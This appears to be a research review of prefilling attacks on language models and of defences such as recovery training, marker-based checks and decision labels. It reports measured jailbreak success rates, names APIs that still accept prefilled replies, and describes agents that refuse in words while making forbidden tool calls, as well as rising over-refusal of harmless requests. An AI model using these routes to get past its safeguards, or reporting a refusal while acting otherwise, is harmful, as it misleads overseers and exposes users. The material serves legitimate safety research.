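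Changing a model's style can also remove refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless tasks, summarising dialogues and turning questions into database queries. The training answers lacked openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which the aligned model was very likely to produce. The gradient was again largest over the first few tokens. After ten steps, the rate of harmful replies to HEx-PHI had risen from 1.5% to 22.1% with the summaries and 13.6% with the database queries. After more than 600 steps, the rates were only slightly higher, at 25.5% and 14.9%.

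The researchers suggest that the large early training steps, which taught the model to drop its friendly opening, also disrupted its refusal phrases at the same positions. The warm-up results fit this explanation. In a separate set of runs on the summaries, a warm-up, which makes the first steps smaller, reduced harmful replies from 23.4% to 3.8% without any constraint on the opening. The constraint without a warm-up left them at 23.1%.

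## What happens when someone else writes the opening of the reply?

Prefilling directly tests the idea of shallow safety alignment. If a model's refusals depend on the first few words of its reply, starting the reply with different words should remove the refusals, even with the same request and model weights.

The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Prefilling fixes the opening, so it tests only the second probability. If alignment is shallow, that probability should be high.

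Qi and colleagues made this measurement on Llama-2-7B-Chat in 2024. For each of their 330 requests, they supplied the start of a harmful answer, let the model write the rest and had GPT-4 judge the result. When the model wrote its own opening, it gave no harmful replies. The rate of harmful replies was 42.1% after 5 supplied tokens, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. The first five tokens accounted for about three-quarters of the rate at 40, as one would expect if safety training had acted mainly on those positions.

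The rate still levelled off well below 100%. Some of the remaining replies may have been late refusals, but others were probably poor answers, since a reply counted as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the worst score. By that standard, even the Llama 2 base model, writing freely, gave harmful replies to only 68.6% of the requests.

An attacker doesn't always have to supply the opening, because a model that samples its tokens will sometimes start differently by chance. When Qi and colleagues sampled replies from the same model under varied settings, the attack succeeded on 54.9% of the requests. Any study that gives the attacker many attempts therefore has to separate the effect of the supplied opening from that of repeated attempts.

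### Fifty open models and 115 attempts

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since had time to respond. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 newer models from six developers. All were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot rely on filters around the model, because whoever runs it can switch the filters off.

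The researchers used 179 clearly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They tried 23 kinds of opening, which they call strategies, with five versions of each, for a total of 115 attempts per request. Two other AI models judged the results without seeing the fixed openings. One rated how much the text would help someone do harm, on a scale from 0 to 5, and the other classified the text as harmful or not. An attempt counted as a success only if the first judge scored it at least 4 and the second classified it as harmful.

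That is a strict standard for a single attempt, but the rule for combining attempts is generous to the attacker. A strategy succeeds on a request if any of its five versions does, and the broadest measure counts a request as answered if any of the 115 attempts succeeds. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the broadest measure would be

1 − (1 − p)¹¹⁵

which is about 69% for p = 1% and 99.7% for p = 5%. A model that refused 19 times out of 20 could therefore score almost 100%. The rule suits an attacker who can try again at no cost, but it doesn't give the chance that any one fixed opening will work.

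For this reason, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a fixed opening, as a baseline, and scored the replies in the same way. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests even without prefilling, so prefilling could add little on this measure, the broadest one. Most Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also had high baselines. The evidence that models are specifically vulnerable to prefilling comes mainly from those that refused most consistently in the baseline, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next.

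With the best single strategy, which allows five attempts, success ranged from 74% on GLM-4.7 to over 90% on Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. With all 23 strategies, success approached 100% on nearly every model.

Qwen3-Next Thinking, the reasoning version, was the one large recent model that seemed more robust. The best general strategy succeeded on about 32% of requests, and at least one of the 23 strategies succeeded on 75%. An opening the researchers designed for this model succeeded on 54.8%, so its apparent robustness came partly from the choice of strategies.

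Larger models were generally no safer. Within the Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS families, attacks succeeded at similar rates at all sizes, and in one family of Qwen reasoning models the larger ones were more vulnerable. The researchers conclude that training data and alignment methods matter more than the number of parameters.

Openings that only expressed agreement were among the weakest strategies, succeeding on an average of 19.6% of requests across six models. Those that also mentioned the subject of the request averaged 47.1%, and the best strategy averaged 73.7%. An agreeable phrase is about as close to pure style as an opening can get, and the opening seems to work better when it also commits the reply to some content.

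Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilling with a more drastic intervention, editing a model's weights to remove its refusals. After editing, Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful replies to 78.2% of requests, its non-reasoning version to 91.6% and GPT-OSS-120B to 98.3%. Fixed openings produced harmful replies at roughly the same rates, but they were given 115 attempts per request, compared with five for the edited models.

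The replies differed more in quality. In a preliminary comparison of clarity, completeness and depth, GPT-5.2 chose the prefilled reply in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS, but the edited model's reply in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases for the two Qwen3-Next versions. So a fixed opening got the Qwen models to comply, but not to give their fullest answers. Safety training may still have affected the later tokens, or the opening itself may have led to thinner answers.

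All of these rates come from automated judges, and the researchers found a few errors in both directions when they checked the judgments by hand. Nobody verified whether the harmful replies were factually correct. The requests were also fairly general, so the results may not apply to technical questions that need more reasoning.

### When the model reasons first

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it replies. This might protect the model by letting it return to a refusal before the reply begins, but it also gives an attacker a second place to insert text.

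In their main test of reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues fixed the start of the model's reasoning but not its reply. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models typically wrote the harmful content in their reasoning, then often refused in the reply. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks, because anyone running the model can read its reasoning and the harmful content there was usually well organised. That makes sense for measuring misuse, but the success rates for these models therefore include cases where the reply was a refusal.

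GPT-OSS was more resistant to an opening placed in its reasoning. The 120-billion-parameter version produced harmful content for only 25% of requests, even with all 115 attempts. It usually noted briefly that the request was not allowed, then refused. The rate rose to at least 99% when the researchers made it skip its reasoning and fixed the start of the reply. An opening tailored to GPT-OSS reached 92.2% without removing the reasoning stage.

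Skipping the reasoning also made GPT-OSS less capable. It normally scored 96.2% on 500 competition mathematics problems, but most strategies that skipped the reasoning lowered its score by 10 to 54 percentage points. The tailored opening lowered it by only 4.8 points. The loss may have less effect on answers to harmful requests that require facts more than reasoning.

*Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) separated the effect of the reasoning from that of the reply's opening. The researchers tested three commercial models on 100 harmful requests under six conditions, with one attempt each, for a total of 1,800 cases. The reply had no fixed opening, the same opening for every request, or one specific to the request. In half of the conditions, the researchers also supplied reasoning in favour of complying, written by an uncensored model. The table shows the share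 of replies that the judge counted as fully harmful.

| Opening of the reply | Supplied reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| None | Yes | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Same for every request | No | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Same for every request | Yes | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Specific to the request | No | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| Specific to the request | Yes | 97% | 76% | 0% |

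The supplied reasoning had no measurable effect by itself. When the reply also had a fixed opening, the same reasoning raised DeepSeek's rate by 46 points in one case and 20 in the other, and Gemini's by 21 and 14.

Struppek and colleagues obtained high rates by fixing only the start of the reasoning, but they let the model continue the reasoning and counted harmful content there. Brůna and colleagues supplied a complete chain of reasoning and judged only what the model wrote after it, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. In both studies, models often refused once they reached the start of the reply, even after a long passage in favour of complying.

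Refusal therefore seems to depend on more than distance from the request. Hundreds of tokens of reasoning may come before the reply, yet a refusal is still likely at its first word. Brůna and colleagues suggest that when a model begins a new reply, many next tokens are plausible, including those that start a refusal, but once an opening is already written, few are plausible except those that continue it. They did not measure the token probabilities that would confirm this, but the explanation fits the earlier evidence from *ShallowDefend* that safety training mainly changes the tokens at which a model either complies or refuses.

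Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded 1%, although up to 8% of its replies in one condition contained some harmful content before breaking off. So a model that writes one token after another isn't inevitably vulnerable to prefilling. But the test doesn't show what protected Haiku. Developers can add filters around commercial models, so the resistance might not come entirely from the model. A 1% rate from a single attempt also can't be compared with a rate from 115 attempts, which could be much higher.

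The study has other limits. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was also one of the models under test. One of the researchers rescored 100 replies by hand and agreed with the judge on 92. The requests came from AdvBench, which has been public since 2023, so developers could have trained on them.

### Who can still fix the opening?

Users can prefill a company-hosted model's replies only if the company's API allows it, and by late 2026 companies had taken different approaches.

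Anthropic once recommended prefilling but has withdrawn it from its newer models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, does not support it, and it can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. Requests with a prefilled reply also fail on Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's migration guide. Developers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with each new message. For some accounts, Anthropic rejects the request if anyone has altered the conversation before that reasoning. It applies this check to every account on Claude Fable 5.2, released in November.

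Brůna and colleagues say that OpenAI's interface ignores an opening supplied by the user. They found that Google's main interface for Gemini 3 no longer accepted one, but that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface still did, and they used the latter for their Gemini tests. They reported the vulnerability to the affected companies in May 2026.

Several Chinese companies offer prefilling as an ordinary feature. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* describes how users can supply the start of a reply, and its interface reference adds that they can supply reasoning text too. Moonshot AI's *Partial Mode* gives users the same control over replies from its Kimi models, and the guide's examples use Kimi K3 by default. The guide suggests using it to give a customer-service bot a fixed greeting, finish a reply that was cut off, or keep a character consistent in role play. Alibaba Cloud has a similar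 mode for Qwen models, which it demonstrates with code completion. Huawei Cloud supports prefilling in its model-hosting service, according to documentation updated in August 2026.

Removing the option from an interface achieves little if people can download the model and run it themselves, as they can with DeepSeek V4 Flash. If the weights are private, removing it blocks the attack, but the model remains just as likely to continue a harmful opening if given one. A closed interface can therefore hide shallow alignment from outside researchers as well as from attackers.

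### Style in the request

An attacker who can't write any of the reply can still choose how to word the request. In "create a list of healthy snacks", the first four words specify a format and the last two give the subject. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether these formatting words affect a model's safety when the subject is harmful.

They collected 2,134 harmful requests from seven existing test sets and used GPT-4o to reduce each one to its subject, without rewording it. They then gave both versions to 36 aligned models, and 32 of them produced harmful replies more often when the request included the style wording. The increase was largest for Mistral models, while Llama and Gemma models showed a small increase or a decrease. Neither model size nor release date was significantly related to the effect.

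The comparison is imperfect because removing a request's first words may leave only a noun phrase, which a model might not treat as an instruction. However, the effect also appeared in a separate controlled experiment that used artificial style wording.

To find out whether fine-tuning could cause the effect, Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions. Depending on the run, the instructions asked for lists, poems or a mix of styles, or had no style wording. The responses contained no safety-related content. Training on lists made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests for lists, and training on poems did the same for harmful requests for poems. Whether the style wording came at the start or end of the request made little difference. Replacing some training examples with ones that had no style wording reduced the effect.

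The researchers suggest that a model that sees many harmless examples in one style learns to associate that style with harmless requests. There is some support for this in the OLMo models, where style wording that had led a model to comply with a harmful request overlapped more with the instruction-tuning data than wording that had not. To counter this, the researchers added a few safety examples in the same styles as the fine-tuning data. Of the six methods tested on three models, only this one fully preserved safety.

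This complicates the claim that fine-tuning changes only style. The 1,000 examples had only a format in common, so the training was stylistic, but it also changed which harmful requests the model would answer.

### Weak protection and recognition of harm

Successful prefilling shows that safety training gives the later tokens little protection, but it doesn't show whether the model recognises the request as harmful. The model may have only learned to recite a refusal. A high success rate is equally compatible with a model that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but continues anyway, because the words already in place make continuing more likely than stopping.

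Several results favour this second explanation. Without a fixed opening, the three models that Brůna and colleagues tested refused almost all of the same requests, so something in each model responds to the harm in them. Struppek and colleagues' tests provide stronger evidence, because the same model wrote harmful reasoning and then refused in a single response. Even if the model had only learned to begin replies to such requests with a refusal, it would need some internal signal to identify them, and that signal must have persisted through the harmful reasoning.

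Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied whether a model can tell that someone else wrote its opening. They used harmless choices, such as tea or coffee, because a model might reject a harmful opening for its content alone. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other option in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as an earlier answer in the conversation.

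The researchers counted an insertion as detected if the model, when asked afterwards, said that some of the text was not its own. They counted it as resisted if the model's final answer moved away from the option in the inserted text. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged its own text. Across all models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08.

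When the foreign text was at the start of the answer, as in the prefilling discussed above, Claude Opus 4.5 identified it as foreign but still followed it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it returned to its usual choice without identifying the text as foreign. A model can therefore have information about its context that doesn't affect what it writes next. This experiment concerned who wrote the text, and recognising harm could work differently, but it shows why compliance alone is poor evidence that a model has failed to notice something.

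Style and content also had separate effects. When Wang and colleagues had a different model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often, but their resistance hardly changed. In all eight models tested, resistance depended mainly on whether the inserted reasoning opposed the model's usual choice.

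## Can a model still refuse once a harmful reply is under way?

A model can detect that a request is harmful and still continue a harmful reply, because ordinary safety training rarely includes examples of stopping partway through. Several groups have trained models to stop. Their results bear on the claim that fine-tuning mainly changes style, which rests partly on the observation that aligned and base models differ most at the start of a reply. If other training data can extend those differences further into the reply, the pattern comes from how developers trained the particular models that researchers measured.

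### Recovery training

Qi and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 examples, each containing a harmful request x, a harmful reply h and a refusal r. During training, the model received the request and the first k tokens of the harmful reply, and learned to write the refusal next. The researchers call these safety recovery examples. Their training minimises

α × E[ −log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) ] + (1 − α) × E[ −log P(y′ | x′) ]

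where E is an average over examples. The first term raises the probability of the refusal. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model does not learn to write them. The second term covers harmless requests x′, each paired with a reply y′ that the original model had written, and keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to what it was. The researchers set α to 0.2. Half the time they set k to 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise they drew it at random from 1 to 100.

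| Test on HEx-PHI requests | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful reply supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens of a harmful reply supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Repeated sampling under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Automatically optimised text in the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model lost little usefulness. Its win rate against DaVinci003 on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

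When Qi and colleagues repeated their KL measurement on harmful answers, the trained model diverged from the base model at later positions much more than the original chat model had. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model's predictions well beyond the opening of a reply. The steep drop in divergence in earlier measurements seems to reflect the examples and rewards that developers had used.

A supporter of the superficial alignment hypothesis could answer that 256 safety examples are very few, so the model must already have been able to break off and refuse. That may be true, but it concerns where the ability came from. A count of shifted tokens would probably show the change as a couple of stylistic words at the point where the reply stops being harmful.

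### How far into the reply does it work?

For *SafeThinker* (2026), Fang, Luo and colleagues applied the same recipe to Llama-3-8B-Instruct as part of a system that uses a classifier to send each request to one of three defences. Without any defence, 68.5–81.5% of attempts succeeded when the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful reply were already in place. With recovery training alone, 0.6% succeeded at each length. The full system did worse on this test than the recovery-trained model by itself, letting through 3.3–5.5%.

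All of these openings were shorter than the longest ones in training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer ones, taken from harmful replies that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They gave each model the first part of a reply and checked the next 50 tokens it wrote for a refusal phrase. After 500 harmful tokens, the ordinary version of Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four test sets. A recovery-trained version refused 47% to 61% of the time.

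The researchers stress that protection declines as the harmful opening gets longer, and that training on longer examples might only lead attackers and defenders to keep using longer openings. But about half of the refusals remained at 500 tokens, five times the longest opening in Qi and colleagues' recipe, so the model seems to have learned something more general than how to stop within the first 100 tokens. The test may also understate the model's safety, since it would have counted harmless text without a recognised refusal phrase as a failure.

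Recovery training didn't help Gemma at all against one method of disguising harmful requests. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on the recovery-trained version and 92% on the ordinary one. Only 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions also erased most of the new refusals, cutting the refusal rate after a 100-token harmful opening from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that their recovery-trained model lost less safety than the original during harmless fine-tuning, though fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its safety.

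### Returning the model to the start of its turn

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to bring refusals back without retraining. A chat model's input includes a short marker, hidden from users, that shows where the assistant's turn begins. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software pauses the reply, adds this marker to a copy of the text so far, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the reply and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the reply.

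With this check, the ordinary Gemma model refused after 500 harmful tokens in 79–94% of cases, depending on the test set. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens without the marker, but more than 95% of the time with it, even after 500.

The formatting marker contains no information about the request, yet it restores the refusal, presumably because safety training taught the model to refuse right after it. This would also explain why some reasoning models refused at the start of the reply after writing harmful reasoning.

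The researchers then looked for a sign of this in the model's internal activations. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless conversations, using the activations at the inserted marker in 30,000 examples. It was more than 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations, and in the prefilling tests it flagged nearly every harmful reply at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. Classifiers that used the activations at the latest word of the reply were consistently less accurate.

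Models also kept information about harm when they failed to act on it. A small DeepSeek model often failed to refuse after the marker, but the classifier still identified its harmful replies. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, Gemma no longer acted on this information, yet the classifier caught more than 99% of cases with a 100-token harmful opening.

A classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that safety training put it there. The experiment covered only fine-tuned models, and a base model might also distinguish harmful from harmless text. Only someone who controls the software can use the check as a defence.

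### Turning a refusal into a harmful reply

Recovery training is designed for replies that start harmfully and should end in a refusal. Lyu and colleagues examined the reverse case, in which harmful text appears partway through a refusal. They first trained Llama-2-7b-Chat further on ordinary refusals. The model still continued with harmful content in 77–86% of cases, depending on the length of the harmful text. A model's tendency to continue the text before it helps it complete a refusal, but also leads it to complete a harmful passage that interrupts one.

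The researchers' remedy is to train the model to resume the refusal. For each training example, they construct 32 versions of the refusal, each interrupted at a different point. They then look for the version from which the current model is most likely to go wrong, using the score

Φ(s) = H(s) − R(s)

where s is the text so far. H(s) is the average log-probability per token of a harmful continuation. R(s) is the corresponding average for whichever of four short refusals the model finds most likely. Suppose that H is −0.4 and R is −2.9 at one interruption, while H is −1.1 and R is −1.3 at another. The scores are 2.5 and 0.2, so the researchers would train on the first, where the model is much further from refusing. With s* for the version with the highest score, training minimises

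λ × E[ −log P(r | x, s*) ] + (1 − λ) × E[ −log P(y′ | x′) ]

with λ set to 0.5. As in recovery training, the second term preserves the model's replies to harmless requests.

The table compares how often three versions of Llama-2-7b-Chat gave harmful replies to HEx-PHI requests when the harmful text was 25 or 100 tokens long. Both kinds of recovery training used harmful passages of exactly 50 tokens.

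| Further training | Interrupted refusal, 25 tokens | Interrupted refusal, 100 tokens | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from interrupted refusals | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training a model to recover from harmful openings also prevented most failures on interrupted refusals, which suggests that the model learned at least part of a general habit of stopping. Lyu and colleagues emphasise instead how poorly this training carried over. Training on interrupted refusals carried over better and did almost as well on harmful openings.

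On Gemma 2 9B, however, training on interrupted refusals involved a trade-off. It reduced failures of that kind to 0.3–6.6%, but left 13.8–29.2% of replies harmful after a harmful opening, compared with 7.1–22.6% for ordinary recovery training. In Llama-2-7b-Chat, this training cut the success rate of automatically optimised attacks on another set of requests from 34.5% to 2.5%. That comparison was only with the original model, so it doesn't show whether ordinary recovery training would have done as well.

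### Why depth is the wrong measure

A better measure of safety training than how "deep" it is would be the probability that the model returns to a safe reply from harmful text, wherever that text occurs. "Deep" suggests that harm starts at the first token and that the only question is how long the model can still stop it. In an interrupted refusal, however, the first 50 tokens may be entirely safe, and the model may still write a harmful reply from the 60th token onwards.

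A graph of KL divergence by position cannot show how likely a model is to break off a harmful reply and refuse. Suppose a base model has a 0.1% chance of doing so at each token, and training raises this to 1%. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence is only about 0.02 bits at each position, which would look almost flat on a graph. Yet over 100 tokens, the chance that the model refuses at some point rises from about 10% to 63%. A model that learned to prefer different synonyms could have a much larger divergence and still never refuse. High divergence late in a reply shows that training changed the model's predictions there, but only a behavioural test can show whether the model became more likely to refuse.

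### Writing the decision down first

*ShallowDefend* uses shallowness instead of trying to remove it. If a short stretch of text determines the rest of a reply, developers can choose what that stretch contains. Its models first assess the user's intent, then write their decision, "comply" or "refuse", on a line of its own, and then reply. The researchers designed this for conversations in which someone spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

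They trained the models by reinforcement learning on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. The simpler of their two rewards is 1 if the label in the final turn matches the conversation's known type and a reply follows the label, and 0 otherwise. Requiring a reply keeps the model from earning the reward with a label alone, but the reward does not depend on what the reply contains.

| Model | Version | Safe replies in harmful conversations | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Harmless requests refused (XSB) |
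|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Instructions only | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | Trained | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

"Instructions only" means the researchers told the model to write the assessment and label but did not train it further. The instructions alone produced about a fifth of the safety gain in Llama and more than half of it in Qwen. XSTest and XSB measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound sensitive. The safety gain had a drawback, as both trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB. General knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed.

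The researchers tested the label's effect by fixing it in 104 held-out conversations. When the label was set to "refuse", even the untrained models wrote only safe replies. When it was set to "comply", the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained models remained far safer than the untrained ones. Training had therefore affected both how the models chose the label and how they wrote the reply.

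In other tests, the label appeared to matter most. Removing it lowered safety on every test and left the model less safe than the original Llama against attacks written by people. Removing the assessment did less damage. In a further run, the researchers trained the model only on the assessment and label, which come before the reply. This was enough to change the replies that followed. The model became more robust, though it also refused more harmless requests.

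The KL evidence in this study is weaker than the evidence from these interventions, because the researchers measured the divergence on a reply that the original model wrote without an assessment or label. The peak near the decision shows where an assessment or label would normally occur.

The design is also, as one would expect, vulnerable to harmful text placed after a "refuse" label. A handful of these tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model stayed safe for longer and weakened gradually, but training helped the Qwen model little. *ShallowDefend* is meant for attackers who control only the user's messages, so this test goes beyond its intended use. Still, it shows that the design puts the refusal decision in a better position without making every later position safe.

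A label such as "refuse" determined whether an untrained model gave a safe reply, even though it fits the description of a formatting token well. It has a fixed place on a fixed line, and software can read it automatically.

### Safety throughout the reasoning

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to spread safety training through a model's reasoning as well as its answer. After a warm-up on 100 examples, they use reinforcement learning with four rewards, scored by GPT-4o. The model is rewarded for identifying the request's risk in its reasoning, keeping harmful material out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two agree, and including useful advice as well as a refusal in the answer.

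They also try to protect the model's other abilities. At each training step, they compute one gradient for safety, gₛ, and another for reasoning tasks, gᵣ. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

g̃ₛ = gₛ − [ min(0, gₛ · gᵣ) / ‖gᵣ‖² ] gᵣ

For example, if gₛ = (3, −1) and gᵣ = (0, 1), the dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The step still improves safety along the first coordinate but no longer works against reasoning along the second.

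The resulting models had high KL divergence from their starting models throughout their responses to safety prompts, and low divergence on general tasks. The paper shows this in curves, without numerical values, and calls it deep alignment. The response format alone would probably cause some of the divergence on safety prompts, because the starting model could easily continue a stock refusal but would be less likely to predict a detailed assessment of a request followed by specific advice. The attacks in the tests disguised the request and did not supply part of the response, so the sustained divergence doesn't show that the models could stop a harmful reply already under way.

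A benchmark that grades reasoning and answers separately shows more clearly what changed. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. The researchers ran two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, with a single reward for a safe response.

| Training | Safe final answers | Sound reasoning about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 24.6% |
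| GRPO with one safety reward | 98.8% | 27.3% |
| PPO with one safety reward | 97.4% | 46.0% |
| *SAVeR²* | 98.9% | 77.9% |

The GRPO and *SAVeR²* models look the same if you see only their final answers. GRPO made almost every answer safe but hardly improved the reasoning, so the stylistic account describes its effect fairly well. *SAVeR²* changed the reasoning too. Both used the same starting model and the same basic learning method, so the difference came from what the developers rewarded. Some of the gain follows from the design, because one reward explicitly targets the kind of reasoning that the benchmark measures. The written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produces the answer.

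The method also worked on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, where sound reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0% and safe answers from 94.6% to 98.8%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%, though one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The more serious drawback was again unnecessary refusals. Sun and colleagues found that the model refused 47.7% of harmless requests on three tests, up from 4.7% before training. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced this to 22.3%, while the average safety score on two tests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

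### Changing the answer instead of refusing

In a safe completion, a model leaves out the harmful part of an answer and still offers whatever help it safely can. The usefulness reward in *SAVeR²* encourages such answers. A separate model first lists safe and helpful advice for each harmful request, and GPT-4o scores the answer by checking it against the list. In the paper's example, someone asks for help with an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details. The original model supplies a template, while the trained model identifies the fraud in its reasoning, refuses, and ends with constructive advice.

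The version of *ShallowDefend* that uses an AI judge has a similar option, which lets models label a request "safe-redirect" and steer the conversation towards something harmless. The simpler reward can't include this label because it checks only the label against a single correct answer, and refusing and redirecting are both acceptable responses to a harmful request. A judge has to read the reply. When *ShallowDefend* sampled repeatedly from the Qwen models with all three labels, 20–30% of the samples switched between refusing and redirecting, but none complied and no attack succeeded.

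Safe completions fit the stylistic account less well than stock refusals, which a base model can largely complete by itself. Training also has to influence which facts and suggestions a safe completion includes, and the tokens that express them are substantive. Redirection can still be unhelpful, as with Llama-2-chat's scavenger hunt.

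## Does a refusal in words carry over to tool calls?

The safe replies in the previous section were all text, and text does harm only if someone reads and uses it. An agent can also act by making a tool call, and if it does, a refusal in words may make no difference.

A tool call usually starts with a fixed marker, which shows that the next tokens are a command for the surrounding software and not a message to the user. The tool's name and arguments follow in a strict format. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a Qwen3 model calls a tool without reasoning first, this marker is the first token it writes. The marker determines whether the software runs anything, although someone sorting tokens by kind would group it with brackets and bullet points because it states no fact.

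Gong and colleagues wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, and kept the pairs in which the verb changed what Qwen3-8B did. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers averaged the difference in the model's internal activations over 300 pairs to get a vector. On held-out requests, adding the vector made the model call the tool for every "discuss"-type request, and subtracting it stopped every call for the "write"-type requests. In long customer-service conversations with many tools, subtracting the same vector stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into calls. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

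Whether the model made a tool call also depended largely on the prompt's formatting instructions. When the prompt included only a template showing how to write a tool call, the model was almost certain to make one. Without the template, it almost never did. When the prompt included the template and also described the tool, the decision depended more on how the request was worded.

Other models' tool calls also tend to open with text that doesn't name an action. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) notes that the first token is rarely the tool's name on a common function-calling benchmark. The opening of a call would add at most one shifted position to a token count like Lin and colleagues'. The rest of the call might add few others, because the prompt already contains the names of the tool and its arguments.

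### Runs that end in a refusal

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models that refuse a request in words also avoid carrying it out with tools. They gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. Each field had seven scenarios in which the user wanted something forbidden, such as private records, and two harmless controls. The models worked under three system prompts: a neutral one with instructions to use the tools to help, a safety one that added an instruction to check authorisation first, and one that encouraged free use of the tools. With repetitions, this produced 17,420 usable runs in February 2026.

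One program checked every tool call against fixed rules, and another searched the final message for refusal phrases and for personal data planted in the tools' results. The researchers call it a gap when a run meets both of these conditions:

- The final message contains a refusal and no planted personal data.
- The model made at least one forbidden tool call.

The table gives percentages of all runs with a forbidden request.

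| Model | No forbidden call: neutral | Safety | Encouraging | Refusal plus forbidden call: neutral | Safety | Encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

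Even with the safety prompt, the model refused in words but still made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of all runs with that prompt. This happened with every model. In 167 of the 219 runs, the model made exactly one forbidden call. Nearly half of the 219 were in legal scenarios, where mentions of privilege and confidentiality readily prompted a written refusal but often did not stop the call.

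Cartagena and Teixeira also calculated the share of text refusals that came with a forbidden tool call. It was 79.3% (211 of 266) for GPT-5.2 under the encouraging prompt and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the safety prompt.

Under the encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 84% of all its runs, which is close to its rate in runs that ended in a refusal, so a refusal in its final message gave almost no information about what it had done. Other models' refusals were more informative. Under the same prompt, GLM-4.7 made forbidden calls in 85% of all runs but in 53.2% of those that ended in a refusal. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26% and 7.2%.

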